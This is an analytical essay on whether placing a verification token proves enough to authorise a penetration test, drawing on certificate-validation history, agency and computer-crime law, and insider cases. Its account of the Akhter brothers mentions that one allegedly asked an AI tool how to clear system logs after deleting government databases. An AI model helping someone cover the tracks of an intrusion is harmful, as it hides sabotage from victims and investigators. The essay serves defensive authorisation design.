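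web.dev says that a notice about an unknown owner means there is a strong possibility that the site has been hacked. The owner has to react quickly, though. Search Engine Journal points out that a verified owner can very easily remove the others, so each hour of delay gives the intruder more time to do it. SecurityWeek passes on Sucuri's advice to verify through the domain name provider, among other methods, to make this harder. An intruder who controls only the web server can delete the owner's file but can't delete a DNS record. Sucuri also wanted Google to send a notice when an owner loses that status, and to step in when many accounts verify the same site within a short time.

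ITPro's *WordPress plug-in vulnerability gives hackers Google Search Console access* (2020) describes a flaw in Google's plug-in for WordPress, a widely used system for running websites. The flaw let any logged-in user of an affected site become its owner in Search Console, even without write access to the server. More than 300,000 sites had the plug-in installed. The security firm Wordfence told Google about the flaw on 21 April 2020, and Google released a fix on 7 May. ITPro reported it as a vulnerability, not as a case of known abuse.

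To remove a false owner, the real owner has to find and delete every token that person used. Google's *I don't recognize this new owner* warns that on a hacked site this is only a temporary solution, because the hacker can probably put the token back. The owner also has to find and fix the vulnerability that let the intruder in.

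## If the intruder already has control, what does a test add?

An intruder who can place a token on a website has already got past the owner's security and can do a lot of damage there, so it might matter little if a testing service mistakes the intruder for the owner. This argument, which comes from a discussion about certificates, is probably the best defence of treating a passed check as permission.

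### Markham's argument

In April 2015, members of the CA/Browser Forum discussed which checks a certificate authority should accept. One check has the applicant put a random value in the web server's .well-known folder, a standard place for files that outside services look up. In the thread *Domain validation*, Jeremy Rowley (2015) of the certificate authority DigiCert considered this at least as good as checks based on WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain. Anoosh Saboori of Microsoft thought it was weaker than the other methods under discussion.

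Gervase Markham (2015) of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disagreed with Saboori. A server uses a private key to show that a certificate is its own. The key is normally on the same disk as the website's files, and the web server has to be able to read it. Markham argued that someone who can write to the .well-known folder can therefore very likely steal the existing certificate (in practice, its key) and doesn't need a new one. They could also replace the site's pages or redirect every visitor to a site of their own. So he saw "no additional risk" in accepting write access to the folder as evidence for issuing a certificate.

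Saboori (2015) replied that this fails if the key is bound to hardware such as a TPM, a chip that uses a key without letting anyone copy it. An intruder could then misuse that key only while on the server, but could take away the key for a new certificate. Markham asked in reply how common that was.

Two days later, Eddy Nigg (2015), a senior manager at the certificate authority StartCom, described a more ordinary exception. Many people install ready-made software on their websites and never set the file permissions properly. An attacker who gets in through such software can write to the site's folders but may not be able to read the key. Nigg accepted that these mostly aren't high-profile sites, but he said many attacks run through them. I find his objection more damaging than Saboori's, because the people who added themselves as owners in Google Search Console seem to have had this kind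 of access.

### The general form

People who assess reports of software flaws often use the same reasoning. Raymond Chen (2013), a Windows developer at Microsoft, gives an example in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*. Someone had reported that a file with a certain name in a certain directory would later force the machine to restart. Only administrators can write to that directory, and an administrator who wants to stop the machine can shut it down. Chen promised a fix but denied that this was a security vulnerability.

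In general, granting a power on proof of control is harmless when that control already provides the power. Chen's example clearly meets this condition, because an administrator of a machine can already stop it. In Markham's example, being able to write a file earns a working certificate for the site. The condition holds there only if someone who can write the file can usually also read the key, which is why Markham wrote "highly likely" and why Nigg's badly configured sites count against Markham's argument.

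It also isn't enough that the intruder could get X eventually. If X would otherwise take months of work, or a skill they lack, handing it over makes the owner's position worse. A reader commenting on Chen's 2024 post on the same theme stated the strict version, which is that the attacker must start with permission to do the very thing they later claim to have achieved.

As with a certificate, an intruder can qualify for a security test by placing a token, but they receive a thorough attack on the systems in scope and a report of what worked. This differs from a certificate in four ways. The permission may cover systems the intruder has not reached, and the report may describe weaknesses they did not know about. The service also does work they might be unable to do themselves, and the owner's staff may mistake the attack for an approved one.

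### When the permission is wider than the proof

According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, two separate bugs in the free certificate service of WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, let applicants in June 2015 get certificates for domains they had not proved they controlled. The first gave an applicant who proved control of a subdomain a certificate that covered the parent domain as well. The second let an applicant who had validated one domain add any other domain to the order before submitting it.

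WoSign (2016) counted 21 certificates from the first bug and 12 from the second. It blamed the first on an engineer who had misunderstood a rule. The system was supposed to add www.wosign.com for free if a customer validated wosign.com, but the engineer had made it add the parent domain when a customer validated a subdomain.

The best-known certificates went to Stephen Schrauger, who describes how he got them in *The story of how WoSign gave me an SSL certificate for GitHub.com* (2016). He ran med.ucf.edu, the website of the medical college at the University of Central Florida. While requesting a certificate for that site, he typed www.ucf.edu by mistake, and WoSign approved that name too, although he did not control the university's main site. He then tried GitHub, a site where programmers store code, which gave each user a subdomain for a personal page. After proving control of his own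 page, he received a certificate that also covered github.com.

Schrauger understood this as an inference from control of a subdomain to control of its parent, and so did Mozilla's first public report, *Incidents involving the CA WoSign* (Markham, 2016). Mozilla's later account attributes both certificates to the second bug, which would have let him add a domain unrelated to his own. The 21 certificates are therefore better evidence about subdomains than the GitHub one. But the GitHub certificate clearly shows where the no-added-risk argument fails, because Schrauger could write whatever he liked on his own page and still had no way to copy GitHub's key or change its home page.

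WoSign noticed the GitHub certificate the next day because "github" was on its list of high-value names. It revoked that certificate but did not look for others, and it fixed the bugs only in August, as part of an unrelated update. The university's certificate was still valid about a year later.

Mozilla's page and a report by the security firm Computest describe other cases in which the proof and the grant did not match. The last row shows a case in which they did.

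| Case | What the requester proved | What the requester received |
|---|---|---|
| First WoSign bug, 2015 | Control of a subdomain's website | A certificate that also covered the parent domain |
| Second WoSign bug, 2015 | Control of any one domain | A certificate that also covered any domains they added |
| WoSign's choice of port, January to April 2015 | The ability to answer on a port of their own choosing | A certificate for the domain |
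| StartCom's StartEncrypt, June 2016 | On some sites, only the ability to upload a file | A certificate for the site's domain |
| alicdn.com, June 2016 | Control of content on that domain | A certificate for that domain |

A port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections. Ordinary users of a shared machine can usually open ports numbered above 1024, so answering on one is weak evidence of who runs the website. A researcher used one of these ports to get a certificate for a university. When Rowley asked whether WoSign had wrongly issued a certificate, Markham replied that the certificate had gone to someone who did not control the domain in the normal sense of the word. This is consistent with his 2015 argument, because that argument covered only people who could already take over the site.

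Computest's *StartEncrypt* (2016) reports that StartCom's new tool let the applicant choose which file on a site counted as proof, so anyone could have obtained a certificate for a site such as Dropbox, where users upload their own files. StartCom took the service offline the day after Computest found the flaw. Nigg, who worked at StartCom, had warned fourteen months earlier that people who can place files on a site may control little else.

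A real attacker was behind the alicdn.com case. The owners told Mozilla that someone had been able to control content on their domain, and according to WoSign's logs, the token was on alicdn.com itself. Mozilla did not blame WoSign for this certificate, but it took a much harsher view of the second bug. Its *WoSign and StartCom* calls the inclusion of unvalidated domain names "very serious". Chrome later stopped trusting both companies, according to Google (2016), after an investigation that began when GitHub's security team reported the certificate. The investigation also found other misconduct, so the penalty can't be attributed to the validation bugs alone.

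### A marketing site and a billing system

Testing services can create the same mismatch without any bug. Suppose an intruder has broken into the software behind a company's marketing site at example.com and can write files in its web root, but has no other access. The company's billing system, at billing.example.com, and the API that customers' programs use to fetch their account data, at api.example.com, each run on a separate machine. The intruder puts a verification token in a file on the marketing site, and under AWS's subdomain rule the verification covers all three.

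| System | What the intruder could do before | What the permission adds |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing site | Change or delete pages, and deceive or attack visitors | A list of the site's other weaknesses, some of which may offer a way back in after a clean-up |
| Billing system | Open the login page, like anyone else | An automated attack on the system and a report of what worked |
| API | Send requests from outside, like anyone else | The same |

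Markham's argument works fairly well for the first row. In the other two rows, the intruder was in the same position as a stranger until the service accepted the token, and the check exists to stop strangers from ordering such tests.

The permission does not break into anything. If the billing system is well protected, the test finds nothing and the intruder is no better off, but the service cannot know beforehand whether it is well protected.

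### What the service supplies

An intruder who controls one directory knows of at least one weakness, the one they used. A good test report describes others and gives evidence that each can be exploited. The company can't take back this information once the intruder has read it, as it could ask a certificate authority to revoke a certificate. If the company discovers the break-in and rebuilds the marketing site, the intruder still has the report on the billing system and can use it without access to the marketing site.

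The service also supplies skill and labour. Some intruders get in by trying one known flaw on thousands of websites, which takes little understanding of any of them. They may not know how to attack a billing system the company wrote itself. An AI agent that can do this, and continue for hours, would help them far more than a new certificate would.

A sensible measure of what a test adds is how much better the service's agent is than whatever the intruder would use instead, which will vary between services and over time. To the extent that equally good tools are freely available and require no proof of control, the service adds little. A defender of the check might use this to excuse tests wrongly granted to intruders. But strangers could use those tools too, so the same argument would imply that services needn't check strangers, which would make the check pointless.

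Finally, a verified test can make hostile traffic look approved. The company's security staff may notice an attack on the billing system, recognise a well-known testing service and assume that a colleague ordered the test. If they ask the service, it may truthfully confirm that someone verified the domain, which would falsely reassure them.

I suspect this last difference matters least, because many intruders would rather work unnoticed. An intruder who uses a commercial service leaves behind an account, a record of the test and perhaps payment details. A noisy test might also lead the staff to the token, and from there to the break-in on the marketing site.

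### When Markham is right about tests too

The argument does carry over to an intruder who has full administrative control of everything in scope. Someone with the main administrator's account for a company's cloud systems can already copy the billing database directly. They are in much the same position as Chen's administrator, so a test that looks for ways into the database gives them little. It could still show them how to return after the company closes the account, so the added harm is small but not zero.

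It also carries over when the test stays within the component whose control the requester proved. If the intruder can rewrite the marketing site and the agent tests only that site, the intruder has already achieved most of what the agent could. "Component" has to be read narrowly, though. As Nigg's example shows, someone who can write to a folder doesn't necessarily control the server. A test that ends with the agent as administrator of the whole machine goes beyond the control that the token proved, even if it never touches another machine.

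A highly skilled attacker may not need the service either. The group behind the Sea Turtle campaign broke into registrars and internet providers, and it would probably have learned little from an automated test. The service could still save such a group work, because an agent can work through many systems while the group's members do something else.

### Narrowing the permission

The harm from a wrongly granted test therefore depends on the gap between what the requester proved and what the service permits. A service can shrink this gap by asking for stronger proof or by permitting less, and certificate authorities have done both. They restricted the ports and paths that count for a file check, which deals with cases like the university's, and later restricted how much a file on one website can authorise.

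The second change came with the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC045* (2021), on the reasoning that a file shows control "over a particular host and service", not over every name in the domain. Since 1 December 2021, a certificate authority may not accept a file on example.com as proof for billing.example.com or for a wildcard certificate, which covers all the names directly beneath a domain. *Validation methods used for Wildcards/ADNs*, a message in the earlier discussion, links the two cases by explaining that an authority that accepts proof for a parent name as proof for every name below it has in effect granted a wildcard. All 22 certificate authorities that voted were in favour, as were Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

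Before this change, Schrauger had called it reasonable to assume that whoever runs the website at a primary domain also controls the sites on its subdomains. AWS still assumes this for penetration tests, so a file on the marketing site can authorise an attack on the billing system. No certificate authority could accept the same file as grounds for a certificate in the billing system's name. Penetration tests seem to need the stricter rule, since the attack could easily do more harm than the certificate.

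The certificate rules are a less useful guide for DNS records. ZeroSSL's *Important Changes to Validation Methods for Wildcard Certificates* says customers can still get a wildcard certificate with a DNS or e-mail check. For DNS, this fits Markham's reasoning, because someone who controls a domain's DNS can already send the billing system's visitors to their own machine, and a certificate for that name adds comparatively little. But they can't read the database on the real billing machine, and a test of that machine might show them how. Control of a name is therefore better evidence for issuing a certificate for that name than for permitting a test of the machine behind it.

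In the invented figures from earlier, about 47.5 of 10,000 requests came from intruders who passed. Suppose that all of them control only a marketing site, that 10% would have broken into the billing system on their own, and that 40% would do so with a test report. The wrongly granted tests then lead to about 14 additional break-ins (47.5 × 30%). If the intruders were skilled enough to succeed 38% of the time without a report, the tests would add only about one. If the service confined each test to the marketing site, the tests would add almost none in either case, unless a weakness there also opened a way into the billing system.

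A service could achieve most of this by requiring a separate file on every host it is going to attack. The intruder on the marketing site could not then include the billing system in the test. The rule would do little to stop someone who controls the DNS account. The service would also have to keep the agent from moving to other machines once it finds a way in, for instance with a signed token that states the agent's scope.

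This would mean extra work for honest customers, since a company with forty subdomains might need several teams to place tokens. AWS already requires names to match exactly for tests on private networks, so a stricter rule for public ones should be technically feasible. The extra token would also mean that the team that runs the billing system would normally hear about the test before it starts and could ask who ordered it.

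## When does an insider with access lack the authority to order a test?

An employee who places a token on the company's website is using access that the company gave them for a purpose, such as publishing pages or maintaining DNS records. That purpose might not include having someone attack the site.

Insiders without a mandate are harder to judge than intruders, because reasonable people at the same company may disagree about whether ordering a test was part of someone's job. A web administrator may be the right person to order one at a ten-person firm but almost certainly isn't at a bank, and neither employer is likely to have written down who can.

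Two bodies of law deal with similar questions. Agency law determines when an employee's act counts as the company's, and computer-crime law determines whose consent makes access lawful.

### What counts as the company's permission

In agency law, an agent acts for someone else, called the principal. Here the agent is the employee and the principal is the company. American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, practising lawyers and scholars.

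Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* defines two kinds of authority. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, in line with what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act that way. Under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal and this belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) points out that the two differ in whose belief counts.

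Suppose the head of IT asks the web administrator to find out before Christmas whether anyone can hack the online shop, and sets aside $5,000 for it. The administrator then has actual authority to order a test, assuming the head of IT had the power to ask for one. If the head of IT says only "make sure the shop stays up over Christmas", it would be hard to reasonably read that as permission to order a test, even if the administrator thinks one would help, since a test could itself take the shop down. "Sort out our security" falls between the two. The administrator's good intentions don't create authority in any of these cases.

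Apparent authority protects outsiders. Suppose a company tells a testing service that Dana handles its security tests, then gives the job to someone else without telling the service. If Dana orders another test, the company may have to honour the order because the service relied on what the company itself had said.

The company wouldn't be bound in the same way if the service had only Dana's word. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent." Anyone claiming apparent agency must prove that the principal caused them to believe the agent had authority, and that they reasonably relied on that belief to their detriment. Ticking a box to declare permission and typing the company's name into a sign-up form are both the requester's own acts, so they aren't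 enough by themselves.

### Is handing over the DNS password such an act?

When a company gives someone the password to its DNS account, a service could argue that a token that person places there results from the company's own act.

This argument has decent support. Barnes (2021), a legal scholar (not the Barnes of the ACME standard), quotes an 1891 article by Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, which says that when a principal employs an agent, "the public understand him to have given the agent certain powers." A principal therefore doesn't have to tell every outsider about each power, because putting someone in a position can be enough. On this view, the company chose to trust one person with its domain name, and outsiders may draw conclusions about that person's powers from that choice.

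The service finds a record in the DNS and assumes that the company gave the requester the password. But an intruder who stole the password can create an identical record, and in that case the company did nothing that could count as permission. The service would need other evidence that the company gave this person the password before it could trace its belief to something the company did.

Even if it had such evidence, it could infer only certain powers from the password. People who manage DNS records add names, move websites and fix mail problems, so an outsider can reasonably assume that they may do those things. Hiring someone to break into the billing system is a much larger step, and a company doesn't imply permission for that by giving someone access to its DNS records.

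The second answer is stronger for an ordinary administrator. A company's announcement that someone is its head of security would be much better evidence of authority to order a test, but a token doesn't contain that information.

Apparent authority determines whether a company is bound by an act it may never have wanted, and so who bears the loss from the misunderstanding. A careful service should ask whether the company actually wants the test, because a service that relies on apparent authority could take down the website of a company that didn't want one and still win in court on that point.

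### British law: who is entitled to control access

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access programs or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17(5), a person's access is unauthorised if they are not themselves entitled to control access of that kind and don't have consent from someone who is.

"Entitled to control access" means having the right to decide who gets in. A token shows only technical control, which is easy to confuse with that right.

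The House of Lords dealt with a closely related confusion in the Allison case. According to SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999), a credit analyst at American Express in Florida could open customer accounts she had not been told to work on. She opened such accounts and passed the information to people who forged credit cards and obtained large sums of money. The United States wanted to extradite Allison, her alleged co-conspirator, from Britain.

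An English magistrate refused to commit him on two of the three charges, relying on an earlier decision, DPP v Bignell. That decision had treated people as authorised if they were entitled to access data of a certain kind, even when they used it for their own purposes. The Lords rejected this reading. The Act concerns authority to access the actual data involved, so permission to open one customer's account does not extend to another account of the same kind. The Lords also found that Bignell had replaced entitlement to authorise access with authority to make the computer function.

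A testing service makes a similar substitution if it treats a working DNS password as a right to let others in. The administrator can run the DNS system, but someone else usually has the right to decide whether the administrator may authorise an outsider to read the customer database.

Section 17(8) of the Act covers acts other than access, such as changing data or stopping a server. It applies both to the person who does the act and to anyone who causes it to be done, so an employee can't avoid it by having a service carry out the attack. An employee who honestly believed they had permission may lack the knowledge needed for a crime, but the test would still be unauthorised and the company would have to deal with its effects.

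### American law: gates that are up or down

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who access a computer without authorisation and people who exceed the authorisation they have.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to search a licence-plate database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Writing for the majority in *Van Buren v. United States*, Barrett (2021) accepted that Van Buren had plainly broken department policy. But she wrote that the statute covers obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, not obtaining otherwise available information for improper motives. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry.

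In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be technical, such as a password prompt, or can also be a limit written into a contract or policy. Lawfare reads another footnote as a hint that the inquiry might rest on authentication, the step where a system checks a user's credentials. EFF, a digital rights group, doubts that clever drafting of terms of service will easily create a restriction that is a crime to break, because the Court refused to let the government turn a rule about purpose into a rule about access by rewording it.

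If only technical gates count, the American Express analyst might have fared differently under this test. Her gate was arguably up, because her employer's system let her open the accounts and the only restriction was in her instructions.

The bigger gap in Van Buren for penetration tests is that the defendant ran the searches himself, so the Court didn't need to decide whether an insider with access can give it to an outsider. An earlier decision, United States v. Nosal (2016), is closer to that question. Former employees of the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry used the login of an assistant who still worked there, with her agreement. The Ninth Circuit held that they had acted without authorisation, because the firm had revoked their access and the assistant had no authority to restore it. Outside testers have usually not had any access revoked, so the case doesn't settle what happens when an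 employee invites them in. It does show that a court may consider who has the authority to share a login, even when the login is valid.

### Recent reforms

Recent changes in the law mostly concern independent researchers who look for flaws without an invitation. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. In December 2025, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. Portugal created an exemption for some good-faith research the same month.

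Such rules can keep a well-meaning person out of court, but they don't let a web administrator consent on the company's behalf. A service that relied on them would also need to explain why an attack that a customer orders and pays for counts as research in the public interest.

### Who signs for a test

Security guidance is more specific than the law about who should approve a test. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) describes a planning phase in which the parties set the rules, agree on the goals, and settle and document management's approval before any testing starts. The guide's template for rules of engagement has a signature page for at least the leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management, such as its chief information officer. The guide also recommends that lawyers help plan intrusive tests.

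SP 800-115 is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by skipping a signature. But it helps show what a reasonable outsider should expect. If senior managers normally approve penetration tests, a service has little reason to assume that an administrator may approve one alone.

The guide also describes covert tests, which upper management knows about and permits but which are kept from the IT staff. The people who can place a token are then often the people who must not hear about the test. A proof-of-control check would require management to tell somebody about the test, and a service that accepted the IT staff's token as permission would be wrong, because permission has to come from upper management.

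### Four disputes over consent

In each case below, someone with a real connection to a system ran or arranged a test that others said they had no right to run.

| Case | Who had the connection or access | Whose consent was in question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randal Schwartz at Intel, 1993 | A contractor who had moved to another division | Intel's, for the division he had left | Three felony convictions, expunged in 2007 |
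| Moulton v. VC3, 1999–2000 | A contractor who maintained a county's emergency-call system | VC3's, for its own server | An arrest, then a civil ruling that the scan had done no damage |
| Imitation of a Democratic Party login page, 2018 | The Michigan party, which used the voter database | The national committee's and its suppliers' | A false alarm that reached the FBI |
| Coalfire in Iowa, 2019 | The state's Judicial Branch, which used the courthouse | The state's or the county's, which was the dispute | Arrests, dropped charges and a $600,000 settlement in 2026 |

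The Oregon Court of Appeals describes the first case in State v. Schwartz (2001). Randal Schwartz, a well-known programmer, had worked as a contractor in Intel's supercomputer division and left after a disagreement. Intel disabled his accounts there but missed one. In 1993, while working for another part of Intel, he used the remaining account, on a computer called Brillig, to run Crack, a program that guesses passwords. Crack found another user's password, which he used to log in and copy the division's password file. He then ran Crack on that file and recovered more than 35 passwords, including the general manager's.

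The court's account suggests that Schwartz hoped to show that the division's security had got worse since he left, and so regain the respect he had lost. He did not report what he had found. His supporters argued that system administrators routinely run Crack to find weak passwords. This is a fair point about administrators who look after the accounts they test, but Schwartz no longer had that job in the supercomputer division.

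Scott Moulton was under contract with Cherokee County in Georgia to maintain the emergency call system. He was worried about a planned connection between that system and a local police department, and scanned the network to see which machines accepted connections. The scan reached a server belonging to VC3, another firm that worked for the county. VC3 objected, and state investigators later arrested Moulton.

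In the civil case that followed, VC3 claimed that Moulton had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The federal court rejected the claim in 2000 because the scan had not damaged VC3's network and the cost of investigating it did not count as damage. Moulton won without showing that he had been entitled to scan the server. In 2001 Congress broadened the Act's definition of loss to include the cost of responding to an offence, so the same argument would be harder to win now. The argument would also help less with a penetration test, which exploits what a scan finds.

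In August 2018, the security firm Lookout found a website that imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the voter database that Democratic campaigns share. The Democratic National Committee reported it to the FBI as an apparent attempt to steal campaign staff's passwords. People working with the Michigan Democratic Party had in fact built the page as a test. Bob Lord, the committee's chief security officer, said that neither the committee nor its suppliers had authorised it, and the state party acknowledged a misstep.

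The Michigan party could presumably decide to test its own staff. But a convincing copy of VoteBuilder's login page also affected the committee and the suppliers that ran the database, who could not tell it from a real attack. A proof-of-control check would not have helped, because whoever sets up an imitation website controls its domain and can place any token there, whatever their relationship to the organisation whose login page it copies.

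### Who could consent to a break-in at the courthouse

The Iowa case raises the same consent problem, though it involved doors and alarms as well as computers. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its physical and computer security. *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says that the branch authorised physical tests at five locations and asked for covert entry after hours.

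A state trooper came across the testers at the Judicial Branch Building, checked their authorisation and let them carry on. One night in September 2019, they set off the alarm at the Dallas County courthouse and waited for the police. By their account, six officers verified who had hired them and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them jailed.

The officers and the sheriff could both have been right about the facts. The Judicial Branch had hired the testers, and the documents could prove it, but that didn't establish that the branch could authorise a break-in at a courthouse that belonged to the county. The Judicial Branch Building didn't raise this problem, because the branch ran that building itself.

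Prosecutors first charged the two men with felony burglary, then reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped it in early 2020. The men sued, and on 21 January 2026 they signed a settlement for $600,000, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, by their lawyer, Diaz (2026). Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch, and criticises the branch for distancing itself from the testers after their arrest.

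De Mercurio and Wynn say that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. But a settlement ends a lawsuit without a ruling on that question, and their statements give only one side. The payment is consistent with the view that the arrest was wrongful. The arrest could have been wrongful even if the county's consent was needed, because people who reasonably rely on a client's written permission don't have the intent that burglary requires. The two men also say that Iowa responded by restricting proactive security tests, which did nothing to fix the flaws they had found.

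The case shows the risk for services that treat a mandate as a simple yes or no. Coalfire had a client, a contract and a named contact who knew about the test, but it still sent two people into a building that another public body claimed authority over.

### When access outlives the job

Schwartz kept an account for more than a year after leaving the division that gave it to him. The case of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter shows how much harm someone can do in an hour.

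The twin brothers worked for Opexus, a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives the timings that prosecutors alleged:

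| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 | The company dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account |
| About 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb finds that he is still connected |
| About 4:56 | Muneeb blocks other users from a government database and orders its deletion |
| About 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs afterwards |
| By about 5:52 | He has deleted about 96 databases |

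TechSpot reports that the company locked Sohaib out but forgot about Muneeb. Both brothers had been employees with working accounts a few minutes earlier. Muneeb's account still worked after the meeting, though he no longer had the right to use it.

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. TechSpot reports that he has since tried to withdraw the plea in handwritten letters from prison. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* reports that a jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court had planned to sentence him on 9 September. In July, the department's page on the case listed a sentencing hearing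 for 16 December 2026, without specifying which brother it was for.

The brothers did not ask anyone for a penetration test, and database access alone would not necessarily have let them place a token. But if a company forgets to close an ex-employee's account with its DNS provider, the ex-employee can pass a new check at any time. Many companies could easily overlook such an account, because staff may use it only a few times a year.

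A former employee may also still have access at the testing service. Suppose an employee verifies the domain from an account opened under their own e-mail address, then leaves, and the company closes all of the employee's company accounts the same day. If the DNS record is still there and the service accepts it, the ex-employee can keep ordering tests without being able to change anything at the company. Tying a record to a user account, as the IETF draft recommends, keeps other people from using it, but here the account belongs to the person who left.

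### Agencies, hosts and shared platforms

A supplier can pass a proof-of-control check for its client's domain. A small business often leaves its domain, DNS and website to a web agency, which may manage dozens of other clients' sites and can place a token for all of them. The agency's contracts probably cover building and maintaining the sites, and whether it may also order tests that attack them depends on what each client agreed to. The client could authorise a test but may not have the passwords and may need the agency's help to pass the check.

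A hosting company has wider control, because it can pass a control check for every site on its machines. ACME's designers accepted this for certificates, but permission for a penetration test depends on who owns each layer. The host can order a test of its own servers, subject to its contracts, but customers have a say over tests of their own applications and data.

A client can also pass a proof-of-control check for a platform it doesn't own. A merchant who rents an online shop, for example, can often pass by publishing a file under the shop's address. The merchant wrote the product descriptions and chose the settings, but the software that takes the orders belongs to the platform and serves thousands of other shops. An attack on the shop would mostly be an attack on that software.

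| Requester | What they can change | What they can approve alone | Whose consent may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agency | The client's website, and often its DNS | A test of the agency's own systems | The client's |
| Hosting company | Every site on its machines | A test of its own machines, within its contracts | Each customer's, for applications and data |
| Customer of a shared platform | Their own pages and settings | A test of what they built, if the platform's terms allow it | The platform's, for the shared software |

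In the American case Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts and messages from several social networks, and Facebook users gave it permission to use their accounts. Facebook told Power to stop, but it continued. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission was no longer enough, because the computers belonged to Facebook. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box, where the friend's permission matters but the bank can still decide who enters the building.

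The court accepted that the users' permission may at first have given Power reason to think it was allowed in. A merchant's consent to a test might have a similar effect until the platform objects, but it would be unwise to rely on that consent for a test that could interrupt thousands of other shops.

Large cloud providers have partly solved the problem by consenting in advance. Amazon, for example, lets customers test what they run on a list of its services without asking first, as long as they follow its rules. A customer who controls an application there and has a mandate from their company then has both permissions they need. On a platform without such a policy, the customer has to ask the provider for permission.

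### Four kinds of unmandated insider

Insiders without a mandate have very different motives, and some mean well. They order a test to prove that a system is weak, perhaps after managers have ignored their warnings. The people behind the imitation VoteBuilder page seem to belong to this group, and Schwartz partly does, if the court was right about his hopes. Such insiders would probably give the report to the company, so the harm comes mainly from outages, false alarms and a supplier seeing sensitive data that it should not have seen. If the service asked who had approved the test, many would admit that nobody had.

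Others wrongly believe that they have a mandate, though they may have one for part of the system. Moulton was responsible for the county's emergency-call system but not for VC3's server. The Iowa Judicial Branch would be another example if the sheriff was right about the courthouse. Such people sincerely say yes when a service asks whether they have permission, so the service learns more by asking who owns each system in scope.

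A departed insider had access for a good reason, and may have had a mandate, but no longer works at the company. Their departure is easy to miss because everything they say about the company may have been true last month. They know its systems and staff, and perhaps still have the signed approval for an earlier test. Some forgot to cancel a recurring test, and others have a grudge.

Malicious insiders know they have no permission, and they want the test's report, the damage it can cause, or both. They most resemble an intruder with a foothold, but they usually know far more about the company. A test of a system they already administer gives them little, just as it gives little to an intruder with full control. A website administrator who wants the payroll records would gain much more from a test that reaches the payroll system, which they can't open with their own account.

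## Which signals separate the owner from an intruder?

To keep intruders out, a service needs evidence beyond the token that an intruder couldn't produce with the access they already have. Someone who can write files in a site's web root can publish the token, add a page that names them as head of security, and change the phone number on the contact page. A service might count these as separate facts about the requester, even though they all come from the same stolen access.

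The table applies this criterion to several signals. It covers only intruders, because an insider without a mandate can pass many of these checks using access the company gave them.

| Signal | What it shows | What an intruder needs to pass | Legitimate requesters it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key of an earlier certificate | The requester can use a key that the site used before | Administrator access to the web server, or a stolen copy | Owners who lost or replaced the key, or whose host keeps it |
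| Same customer account as before | The request comes from the earlier customer's login | That login | New customers |
| Token in place for two weeks | Nobody has removed it | Any foothold that nobody notices | Anyone who needs a test soon |
| No recent transfer of the domain | The registration has not just changed hands | Any foothold that leaves the registration alone | Recent buyers |
| Registrar account | Control of the domain name at its highest point | That account | Staff and outside testers without the login |
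| Cloud account | Control of the machines that run in it | That account | The same, and owners who use no cloud provider |
| Confirmation from a known contact | Someone whom the service reached separately agrees | Control of that channel too, or a contact who is easily fooled | Companies with outdated contact details |
| No signs of a break-in | The tester noticed none | Care in covering their tracks | Owners who want a test because they suspect a break-in |

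### Continuity with the past

An intruder may control everything the owner controls today and still lack something the owner had last year. *Extended Security Considerations for the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ESecACME)* (Fiebig and Borgolte, 2019), an IETF draft that lapsed in March 2020, suggests that certificate authorities ask for more than the usual check if the public logs show an earlier certificate for the name. The requester could pass a DNS challenge protected by DNSSEC, or prove that they have the earlier certificate's private key. The draft is mostly about attackers who inherit an abandoned address, like the new customer behind promo.example.com, and attackers who intercept traffic on its way to the server.

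The authority can test for the key with a dedicated challenge, or it can fetch the token over an encrypted connection and check whether the server presents the earlier certificate. Both methods stop the new customer at promo.example.com, who has a different machine and no key. But fetching the token doesn't stop an intruder who can write to the real web root, because the real server will present the owner's certificate and then deliver the intruder's file. A testing service would therefore need the dedicated challenge.

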